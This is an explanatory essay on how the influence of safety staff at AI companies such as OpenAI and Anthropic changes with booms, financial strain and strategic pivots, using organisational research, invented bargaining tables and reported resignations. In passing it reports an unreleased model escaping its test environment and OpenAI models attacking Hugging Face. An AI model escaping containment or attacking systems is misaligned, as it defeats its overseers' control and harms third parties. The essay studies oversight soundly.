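# How the influence of safety staff inside AI companies shifts with company fortunes

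## What AI safety staff do and how their influence can be judged

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), employ people to find and reduce the dangers of their products. These safety staff answer to the same executives as the colleagues who build and sell the models, and they often hold the same kind of shares. They can ask for a delay, for more testing or for computing time that someone else wants, and executives can agree or refuse. Observers disagree about how the influence of safety staff changes when a company grows rich, runs short of money, falls behind its rivals or changes strategy. Some think safety staff gain influence when the company prospers, while others think they lose it. A third group thinks money matters less than accidents, laws and the powers safety staff have in writing.

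Influence means the power to change what a company would otherwise do. Formal influence comes from written rules, such as a right to delay or block a release. Informal influence depends on persuasion, reputation, access to leaders or the threat of leaving. A safety team that recommends a release executives had already decided on has not influenced that decision, even if the team has a large budget.

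### The teams and the decisions they can touch

Job titles vary, but most safety staff do one of four kinds of work. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and look for models that deceive people or get round their instructions. Safeguards teams build the filters and monitors that stop users from, say, getting help with a weapon. Risk evaluators test what a new model can do before its public release, such as whether it could break into well-defended computer systems. Ethics teams, which many technology companies call "responsible AI", look for products that treat some groups unfairly or invade people's privacy.

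Safety advocates are a wider group than safety staff. They are all the people inside the company who press for more caution, including lawyers and chief executives. Some safety staff are not advocates, such as an evaluator who privately thinks the company is too cautious. The distinction matters because a company can shrink its safety teams while its leaders grow more worried about safety, or hire hundreds of safety staff who have no support from senior leaders.

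The research budget is the earliest decision that safety staff can influence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's published rules on tests and safeguards, commits it to a public roadmap of safety goals, partly because such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety work also competes for computing time, because safety experiments and monitors run on the same chips that train new models and serve paying customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

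Risk tests can change how a company treats a particular model. OpenAI's rules define levels of dangerous capability in advance, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the top level, Critical, for the first time, because with the right tools Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Safety staff may also have influence before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

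Formal power is easiest to see in release approval, and companies distribute it differently. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or someone they name decides. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's policy gives more power to a single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and deployment decisions together with the chief executive, reviews major contracts and oversees whether safety work has enough resources. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models pose similar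 risks anyway.

Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months and shares the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, which gives more people information they could use to object. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also requires a report on each model it covers, and bars release while OpenAI itself judges the remaining risk unacceptable.

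### Booms, financial strain and pivots

A boom is a period when a company's revenue, funding or valuation (the price investors put on the whole company) grows quickly. Financial strain is a period when the company lacks cash, cuts costs or struggles to raise money. A pivot is a change in what the company mainly sells or how it organises itself to compete, such as when a research laboratory becomes a subscription business.

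A company can be successful and short of resources at the same time. A very profitable company may dismiss staff to pay for data centres. A young one may double its sales every year and still lose money because it spends more on chips and salaries than customers pay. Scarcity can also result from success. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that the company stopped taking new customers for its $200 subscription. Slack is the resources a company has beyond what it needs to keep running, and a safety team can hope to draw on slack more than on revenue. A safety researcher who needed chips that month would have found little slack, even though the company was booming.

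A boom also changes employees' finances. AI companies pay partly in equity that vests over several years, and employees who leave early lose the unvested part. If an engineer receives shares worth $4 million that vest in equal parts over four years, leaving after one year costs her $3 million, or $9 million if the company's valuation has tripled by then. Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private, unless there is a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from employees. If the company lists its shares on a stock exchange through a public share offering, employees can usually sell after a waiting period. An employee who expects either event soon has a reason to stay until she has sold her shares, after which she can afford to resign.

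### Four signs of influence

Outsiders cannot observe influence directly, so they look for signs of it, the most visible being resources such as headcount, budget and computing time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. This may have been a gain for safety staff, but money can pay for research that affects no decisions. A company would also fund some safety work anyway because it improves the product, since customers prefer a model that follows instructions. And a team that doubles in size still shrinks as a share of the company if the rest quadruples. The time spent on safety reviews is just as hard to interpret. The Decoder, a news site, noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its reviews since GPT-4; the company's head of preparedness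 replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Shorter reviews could mean that testers have less influence or that they have better tools.

Formal power has the advantage that anyone can read the rules. In 2023, for example, OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, starting with GPT-4. But the company that writes such rules can also rewrite them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI of the February 2026 rewrite, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, so the strength of the promise depends on the company's position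 relative to its competitors. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from roughly the last three months of that period. Some of the changes were trivial, and one gave the oversight trust new powers, so frequent revision does not prove that the policy is getting weaker, but it does mean that a written right may last only until the next version. A veto that nobody has used is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that everyone respects the veto or that nobody dares to use it.

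Whether an objection reaches anyone who can act on it often depends on access to leaders, and outsiders rarely know which staff have that access. OpenAI did not name the executive its catastrophic-risk leads report to until August 2026, when it denied having disbanded their team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Access also does not guarantee influence, since a chief executive can meet the head of safety every week and change nothing.

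The remaining measure, whether safety staff changed decisions, comes closest to the definition of influence but is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the company would have done otherwise. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two grounds for concern: a security incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The evidence about Astra came from risk testing, but the incident would have alarmed executives even at a company with no safety staff. It is not known how much each contributed to the slowdown, and a company short of chips has another reason to slow down.

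### What the public record leaves out

People who resign in protest sometimes explain why publicly, as several did between 2024 and 2026. A researcher who persuades a product team to accept a two-week delay seldom announces it, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. A count of public events will therefore include many defeats and few successes. Company announcements have the opposite bias, since a company benefits from publicising a pause but not from listing the objections it overruled.

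The largest gap in the evidence concerns the safety staff who stay. They may stay because executives listen to them, because their unvested equity is too large to abandon, or because they have stopped objecting, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart. The problem is worst for comparisons over time. If a boom makes leaving more expensive, resignations should fall, and an observer could easily mistake the decline for a sign that staff are content.

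### Persuasion without authority

Interviews include some people whom news coverage misses. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019, before the present AI boom. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team. Eleven did the work in their own time, outside their official job, which makes them advocates more than safety staff. Most said their organisations acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. Some used the fear of such pressure to persuade colleagues, asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative outlet ProPublica found out.

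The obstacles were mundane. Nobody was sure whose job the work was, performance reviews were based on revenue and clicks, and most interviewees had no measure of what they achieved. A review process that did not depend on one person's energy helped, as did a route for taking problems to management and the argument that fixing a fault before launch is cheaper than fixing it afterwards. At a workshop on the early findings, several groups went further and asked for the power to stop an AI system regardless of any other consideration.

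Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, in more detail. They contacted over 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics workers, with four machine-learning employees from outside the field for contrast. The ethics workers said colleagues were usually friendly but then ran out of time for ethics work before a launch. Without authority to require changes, the workers relied on diplomacy. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. A director at a large company said he had never needed the fairness team and that fairness problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company's algorithms for racial bias.

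Two of these findings relate directly to company fortunes. Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, which left ethics workers short of time. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on to persuade people; one intern had three bosses in three months. If this happens at companies generally, safety staff could lose informal influence when a company changes strategy, even if nobody intends it. Speaking up was also personally risky. One man left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become its whistleblower and to have no protection.

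Neither study can show how influence changes over time, because neither followed the same companies through good years and bad. Both samples depended partly on referrals, and many of the people whom Ali and colleagues approached refused because of non-disclosure agreements, so a milder form of the selection problem remains. Most of the interviewees worked on fairness and accountability, not on catastrophic risk. Still, the pressure for speed also appears in later work. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers at technology companies. They identified four factors that shaped how these researchers dealt with possible harms, one of which was a culture that put innovation and speed first.

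### A bargaining condition

People without authority can still leave. A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, shows when that threat should work. Let p be the chance that staff leave if executives overrule them, C the cost to the company of losing them, and D the cost of the delay they ask for. The company yields when

p × C > D.

The figures below are invented.

| | p | C | p × C | D | Result |
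|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 0.4 | $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | Company yields |
| During the boom | 0.1 | $200 million | $20 million | $40 million | Company overrules them |

In the example, the boom makes the staff four times as costly to lose, because rivals bid for the same people and a public walkout could frighten investors. Delay also becomes four times as costly, since the company misses more sales each month without the product. If nothing else had changed, the staff would still have won, because the expected cost of losing them would have been 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million, twice the cost of the delay. They lose because their unvested equity has grown and the chance that they leave has dropped from 0.4 to 0.1.

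Dividing both sides by C shows that the company yields when p is greater than D/C, which is 0.2 in both rows. If the cost of delay, D, rises faster than the cost of losing staff, C, this threshold rises, and once D exceeds C, even a certain departure won't make the company yield. If C rises faster, the threshold falls. With C at $500 million, a 0.1 chance of departure carries an expected cost of $50 million, enough to make the company yield even during the boom. Whether prosperity helps or hurts safety staff therefore depends on which of p, C and D changes most.

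The condition omits several factors. Executives may yield because they believe the warning, in which case the harm they expect to avoid also belongs on the left-hand side. A binding veto makes the calculation irrelevant. In practice, the decision also depends on the executives' estimate of p, which employees can raise by threatening to leave as a group and the company can lower by granting new shares. And p does not stay low throughout a boom. If a tender offer lets the same staff sell enough shares to bring p back up to 0.3, the threat is worth $60 million, more than the $40 million cost of the delay, and the company yields again.

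## The view that prosperity strengthens safety staff

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that commercial success and safety support each other. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need to work on frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or retrain it need a company that builds its own, since renting another company's model doesn't give them enough access. Frontier models are expensive, so a company needs a great deal of money to do this research.

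The post did not say that the money should come from customers. One reader of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that if Anthropic was releasing Claude "just to fund further safety research", it should say so. Anthropic was more direct in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave. The company wrote that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

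In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top and explains how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He adds that a leading company can pull its rivals up "with more force", but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The same mechanism could help safety staff inside the company, since executives will hesitate to drop a practice that attracts recruits, though it can only protect practices that recruits know about.

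Anthropic also wants to influence governments, and Amodei's second essay proposes laws on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of AI development. Size and success may help the company less with governments. When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

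Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI go further and deny that safety and capability inherently conflict. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that they argue more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. If so, safety staff need little power to get much of their work funded. But Nolan adds that when a more powerful model departs from users' intentions, the consequences can be more severe. Customers will complain about a model that ignores instructions every day, but they may never see a failure that happens once in a million uses, so they give executives little reason to pay for preventing it.

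### From a richer company to stronger staff

Anthropic's argument is mostly about what a careful company can achieve, so concluding that prosperity strengthens its safety staff requires three more assumptions. The first is that growth creates spare resources and executives use some of them for work with no immediate return, such as a three-year study of deception in models. The second is that competition for researchers gives safety staff bargaining power. The third is that executives take warnings more seriously as the company's brand becomes more valuable, because they have more to lose from an accident.

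All of these steps are empirical claims, although the one about the brand also involves some arithmetic. An accident that cuts a company's valuation by 5% costs $500 million if the company is worth $10 billion, and $50 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. Whether accidents cut the valuations of large and small companies by the same percentage is an empirical question. The cost of delaying a product also grows with the company, so a larger possible loss from an accident does not by itself make executives more cautious.

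Even the first step of this argument is less secure than it looks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the share filing, notes that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. In November the company raised another $81.3 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). All this cash would cover less than a third of the computing commitments. Revenue has to pay for the rest, so it is unclear how much Anthropic is free to spend on other things.

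### Slack and threat

Richard Cyert and James March developed the theory of slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, each of whom needs some payment to stay. Slack is what remains after those payments. It builds up in good years because people's demands rise more slowly than the company's income. In bad years the company can use it up before having to cut payments so far that members leave. Slack also funds projects that a department strongly wants but executives would refuse if money were tight, and much safety research fits that description.

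The theory only partly supports the prosperity view. Slack comes from growth that exceeds expectations, so a company can grow enormously without gaining any if its investors, suppliers and employees expected the growth and have already claimed the proceeds. Cyert and March also thought that slack lets a company satisfy departments with conflicting goals without choosing between them. A rich AI company can fund the safety team's research programme and still keep the product team's launch date, so the safety team gains resources without changing the launch.

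A second theory, from Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), is that people, groups and organisations react to serious threats in similar ways. They take in less information, fewer people make the decisions, and everyone falls back on familiar habits. In an AI company short of cash, this would make it harder for a risk evaluator several levels below the chief executive to get a warning heard. However, a head of safety who is one of those few decision-makers might gain influence, and a company with a strong habit of testing before release might keep testing.

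Staw and his co-authors built their case entirely from existing studies. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei reviewed the research since then in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) and still called for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. This matters for AI companies because, if falling behind a rival counts as a threat, a company could become rigid in the middle of a boom. Growth itself can also be stressful, so Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, considered the theory in relation to Australian firms that grew quickly between 2005 and 2010.

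### Power when resources are scarce

Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer tested a related idea in *The Bases and Use of Power in Organizational Decision Making* (1974). They studied how the University of Illinois divided several resources among 29 departments. Power helped departments most in competing for graduate fellowships, the scarcest resource and the one most important to them. It made no difference for summer faculty fellowships, the least scarce and least important. The most powerful departments tended to be those that brought in outside grants, followed by those with national prestige and large graduate programmes.

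In a companion paper from the same year, Pfeffer and Salancik measured departments' power by interviewing department heads and by checking which departments had seats on the university's main committees. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after they allowed for workload, national rank and number of staff. The more powerful a department was, the less its funding depended on its workload.

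A simple formula shows what this would mean for a safety team. Suppose that a team's share of the budget is

share = (1 − λ) × w + λ × v,

where w is the share its workload would justify, v is its share of power in the company, and λ is the weight that power carries, between 0 and 1. If Salancik and Pfeffer's result holds more generally, λ rises as money becomes scarce. The table uses invented figures for two safety teams with the same workload, one weak and one strong. In good times the company spends $1 billion and λ is 0.2. In hard times it spends $600 million and λ is 0.7.

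| | w | v | Good times | Hard times | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safety team | 10% | 4% | $88 million | $35 million | 60% |
| Strong safety team | 10% | 16% | $112 million | $85 million | 24% |

The company cuts its total spending by 40%, but the weak team's budget falls by more than that and the strong team's by less. Whenever λ rises, the teams with the least power relative to their workload lose the largest fraction of their budgets. Most safety teams are probably weak in this sense, because they don't bring in money as the strongest Illinois departments did. A safeguards team might be an exception if banks buy the product because of the team's filters.

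Salancik and Pfeffer compared scarce resources with plentiful ones, not good years with bad, so applying their result to a company in trouble takes an extra inference. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) gives that inference some support. It followed a university's budgets over time as well as comparing departments, and found that coalition politics was easiest to detect when resources were relatively scarce. Neither study covered a company, let alone one that could go bankrupt.

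### Scarce researchers

The labour-market version of the view rests on the scarcity of AI workers rather than on slack. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argued that AI workers had won concessions from their employers partly because they shared a strong culture and partly because demand for them exceeded supply. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

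The best-known success was at Google. In April 2018, 3,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. To explain results like this, Belfield used five factors from research on bargaining between unions and employers, and judged that four of them favoured AI workers:

- Large technology companies sell products that need constant maintenance, mostly to the public, so a strike or bad publicity hurts them quickly.
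- The companies cannot operate without highly skilled staff.
- Demand for those skills exceeded supply.
- AI workers were willing to act on their objections. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favored employers because few of the workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

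On this view, a boom should help safety staff because greater demand for their skills makes them harder to replace, although unvested equity may also make them less likely to leave. Belfield had other doubts about the future, because universities were training more specialists and a larger workforce might be less united.

Belfield did not discuss the possibility that AI could make researchers easier to replace, even at a company that is growing fast. This could happen if models can do more of a researcher's work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei attributes the recent acceleration of AI mainly to its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The engineers who train the best models may also be harder to replace than the people who test them, in which case scarcity would favor the engineers. Safety staff would then need those engineers' support, much as the opponents of Maven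 needed that of thousands of colleagues.

### Money without authority

Critics can accept much of this and still deny that prosperity gives safety staff influence. A safety team may have thousands of chips but no say over the release date. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Cornell professor Sarah Kreps says the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly". Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the danger is the race for market share and investors' cash, and that Anthropic is winning it. Some insiders share the worry. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

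Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to stay true to its mission. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre. Supporters of this view could add that a company close to bankruptcy can hardly accept any delay, whatever formal powers its safety staff have.

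The reply is reasonable, but it implies that prosperity matters less than it first seemed to. Money lets leaders who already want to be careful act on that wish, but it also lets leaders who don't replace anyone who objects. Sacrifices by Anthropic's founders would show that they care about safety, but not that their safety staff persuaded them. There are also limits to what even a very rich company will give up alone. Mowshowitz interpreted the share filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

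### What the view predicts

If this view is right, safety teams should receive more money and computing time in a boom, and executives should agree to more of the delays and tests the teams request. Bigger budgets alone would support only the claim about slack. Safety researchers with offers from other companies should also win more arguments than colleagues who would be easy to replace.

If this view is right, companies under financial strain would cut safety teams by more than the average for other departments, and a smaller group of executives would make the decisions. Long-term alignment research would suffer most because it brings in no revenue soon, while safeguards that customers insist on would survive.

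The prediction for a pivot depends on why the company changes direction. A company with money to spare that wants to try something new can keep its safety projects. If it changes direction because a rival has overtaken it, threat-rigidity suggests that its leaders will consult fewer people, including safety staff. A move from research towards selling products could weaken safety staff even if revenue rises. Belfield thought that companies would probably keep depending on highly skilled staff, but that those that turned from research to implementation might not need such skilled workers.

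The view would be hard to defend if executives at companies with resources to spare overruled safety staff more often as more money came in, or if safety staff regularly won arguments at companies running out of cash.

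## The view that prosperity weakens safety staff

Several people who have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that commercial success has worked against safety. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, argued in an essay republished by DT Next that the company was building an "economic engine" that would tempt it to override its own rules. Samuel Marks of Anthropic blames commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that the company "sprints from one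 launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

If Marks is right about senior employees, leaders have already heard the warnings, so something other than ignorance must stop them from acting. People who think prosperity weakens safety staff point to four effects of growth.

### How growth could cost safety staff their influence

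The simplest reason is that delaying a launch costs a larger company more money. Suppose a new model will raise revenue by 10%. Each week of delay then costs about $2 million in sales at a company that earns $1 billion a year, and about $96 million at one that earns $50 billion. The product team can show the chief executive that number, while the safety team can usually offer only a rough estimate of how much another week of testing would reduce the risk of an accident. As the number grows, executives ask for stronger evidence before they agree to wait, and evaluators who expect a refusal stop asking for the less urgent tests. Frequent launches make this worse. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted more than 20 OpenAI model updates in the year to February 2026, or one about every two and a half weeks. Many were presumably minor, but at that pace even a short delay to one launch can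 overlap with the next.

Growth also changes who works at the company. Anthropic went from about 300 employees to 950 in less than a year before deliberately slowing its hiring, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. If, for example, 20% of the first 300 employees at such a company would back a colleague who asked for a delay, but only 10% of the next 650 would, the number of supporters would rise from 60 to 125 while their share of the staff fell to 13%. Safety staff who rely on persuasion would then find fewer supporters in each launch meeting and more colleagues whose targets depend on the launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which risk research was appropriate to publish.

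Hiring doesn't necessarily weaken safety staff. In the month that Anthropic appointed its first chief financial officer and a new head of product, it also hired Leike to lead a safety team. An employee with a veto also loses little influence when safety staff become a smaller share of the workforce. But growth doesn't automatically bring in expertise. According to a Chinese account of Robinson's essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control.

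Investors and commercial partners also add pressure. A growing AI company needs money for chips, and the people who supply that money may want board seats, revenue targets or rights to sell the models. Once executives have promised an investor a revenue figure or a customer a delivery date, a safety delay means breaking a promise to someone who can withhold the next payment.

Hitzig's argument about advertising is a version of this. She did not think ads were immoral, and accepted that they could help keep AI available to people who can't afford $200 a month. But people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she worried that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI promised to label ads, put them at the bottom of answers and keep them from affecting the answers. Hitzig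 expected the first ads to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because revenue would come to depend on how much people used the product. She cited Facebook, which promised users control of their data and a vote on policy, then abolished the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission found that some changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control made private information public.

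This may not be an argument about prosperity. A company that could afford to give its product away would not need advertisers, so the ads could equally be a sign that money was short. Hitzig describes dependence on whoever supplies the revenue, and her remedies address that dependence. She proposed a surcharge on business customers to subsidise everyone else, which would reduce the need for ads. Her alternatives were an independent board with binding powers over the use of personal data in advertising, or a trust or cooperative that would hold the data for users.

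Finally, unvested equity makes dissent more expensive for individual employees as the company's valuation rises. Even an employee who isn't greedy may decide, with eight months to go before her shares vest, that she can do more good from inside, and raise an objection in conversation that she would otherwise have put in writing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up all his Anthropic shares. He had worked there for four months and his shares would have started to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear. Employees who wait for their shares to vest before they resign keep the money but may lose credibility. 凤凰网 quoted an online commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they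 had held and sold.

### Drift towards the edge of safe operation

These pressures can take effect without anyone deciding that safety matters less. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) models how ordinary, sensible decisions can move an organisation towards an accident. Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, thought that investigators put too much weight on the last person to make a mistake.

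The model represents ways of doing a job as points in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company fails. Beyond the second, it demands more effort than staff will accept. Beyond the third, the limit of acceptable performance, people may lose control of the hazard they are managing. People keep trying small changes to how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Two pressures, which he called gradients, give this movement a direction. Managers push work away from the first boundary by seeking lower costs, and staff push it away from the second by looking for easier methods, so together they push it towards the third.

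Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only for as long as someone keeps them going. People also try to stay on the safe side of where they believe the third boundary lies. That boundary is hard to see in a system with several layers of protection, because one layer can fail without visible effect while the others hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe may also depend on shortcuts in departments she knows nothing about. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for different aspects of the ship's design and operation had each tried to be cost-effective, and none of them could see how all their decisions combined.

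Suppose an AI company allows eight weeks to test each model. Before one launch, a new tool lets the evaluators finish in six, so managers allow six weeks for the next. The tired evaluators then reuse some old results because the new model looks similar, and they expect monitors to catch any misuse after release. The monitoring team investigates fewer alerts because the evaluators have passed the model. Each launch goes well, and everyone takes this as evidence that the shorter schedule is safe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) calls this false assurance from prior success. Executives have not overruled anyone, but the safety staff have less influence because managers now set the launch date before asking them.

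OpenAI's practice of "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge, can look like this kind of drift, but it has a respectable defence that Rasmussen's own advice partly supports. He thought extra safety margins tend to wear away under pressure, and that it works better to make the boundary visible and let people learn to cope near it. Small failures are one way to find the boundary. The defence fails if the first serious failure cannot be undone, which is why Robinson wrote that "the time for trial and error is over".

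OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed its safety tests, the same week Robinson's essay appeared. At least one boundary therefore held during a boom. Research on drift also tends to start from disasters and work backwards, so it provides little evidence of how many organisations drifted for a while and then stopped.

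### When accidents become more expensive too

A rising cost of delay does not by itself weaken safety staff. Let q be the amount by which extra testing reduces the chance of an accident, A the cost of that accident to the company, and D the cost of the delay. Executives who care only about the company's money should agree to wait when

q × A > D, or equivalently q > D/A.

Suppose a two-week delay for testing would cost $20 million and an accident would cost $2 billion. The testing is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than one percentage point. If a boom quadruples both costs, this threshold stays the same, and safety staff need no stronger evidence than before. If the cost of delay quadruples but the cost of an accident only doubles, the threshold rises to two points, and executives will refuse some requests they would have granted before. If the cost of an accident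 grows faster than the cost of delay, the threshold falls, which helps safety staff.

As a company prospers, its expected loss from a serious accident may grow more slowly than its loss from a delay. Outsiders would bear much of the damage from an accident, and the company cannot lose more than it is worth. A delay also reduces sales this quarter, whereas the accident may never happen, or may happen after the executive responsible has left. But the most a company can lose rises with its value, and a company about to sell shares to the public has an unusual amount to lose from a scandal. It is therefore hard to say in general which loss grows faster, and the answer could change within a single boom.

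### Wealth or rivalry

Much of the testimony for this view is about competitors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bring forward some releases in response. OpenAI was reacting to a stronger rival rather than to a sudden increase in its own wealth.

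Coxon's account also supports this view. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety, according to The Business Journal (2026). Yet eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners at the time, even though it was booming. He feared that a careful company would eventually accept greater risks to avoid falling behind.

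Even a charity with no revenue could face pressure to train much smarter models quickly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for doing so was the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Rasmussen also blamed competition. Read literally, his model implies that managers at a rich company should have less reason to push for savings, because the company is further from economic failure. One of his shipping examples began with the depressed market of the 1980s, when competition left insurers and national authorities unable to restrain shipowners. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* likewise attributes the pressure on AI companies to commercial competition and the rivalry between the United States and China. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) puts more weight on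 incentives inside organisations, which draw effort towards better functionality because people see safety work as a source of cost and delay. Those incentives could exist at a rich company or a poor one.

To separate the two causes, it helps to ask how each mechanism would work in a company that had only wealth or only rivals.

| Mechanism | Rich company, no close rivals | Poor company, close rivals |
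|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Weaker, because customers will wait | Strong, because customers may leave |
| Hiring | Strong | Weak, because the company hires few people |
| Investors and partners | Weaker, because the company can refuse their money | Strong, because it needs their money |
| Unvested equity | Strong | Weak, because the shares may end up worthless |

Hiring and equity are the mechanisms that depend most clearly on wealth, but the evidence for them here is thin. Headcounts do not show whose arguments prevailed, and the employee whose loss of equity is best documented resigned anyway. The evidence that competition weakens safety staff is stronger, although it also rests mostly on what insiders have said about motives. Booms also attract competitors, so wealth and competition usually increase together. The most informative case would be a company whose revenue grew while its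 lead over rivals widened, because if its safety staff still lost influence, wealth would be the likelier cause.

### Predictions for a boom, financial strain and a pivot

If this view is right, companies in a boom will allow less time to test each launch and will refuse more often when safety staff ask for a delay. Resignations should be rare while employees wait for their shares to vest, then more common once they can sell them.

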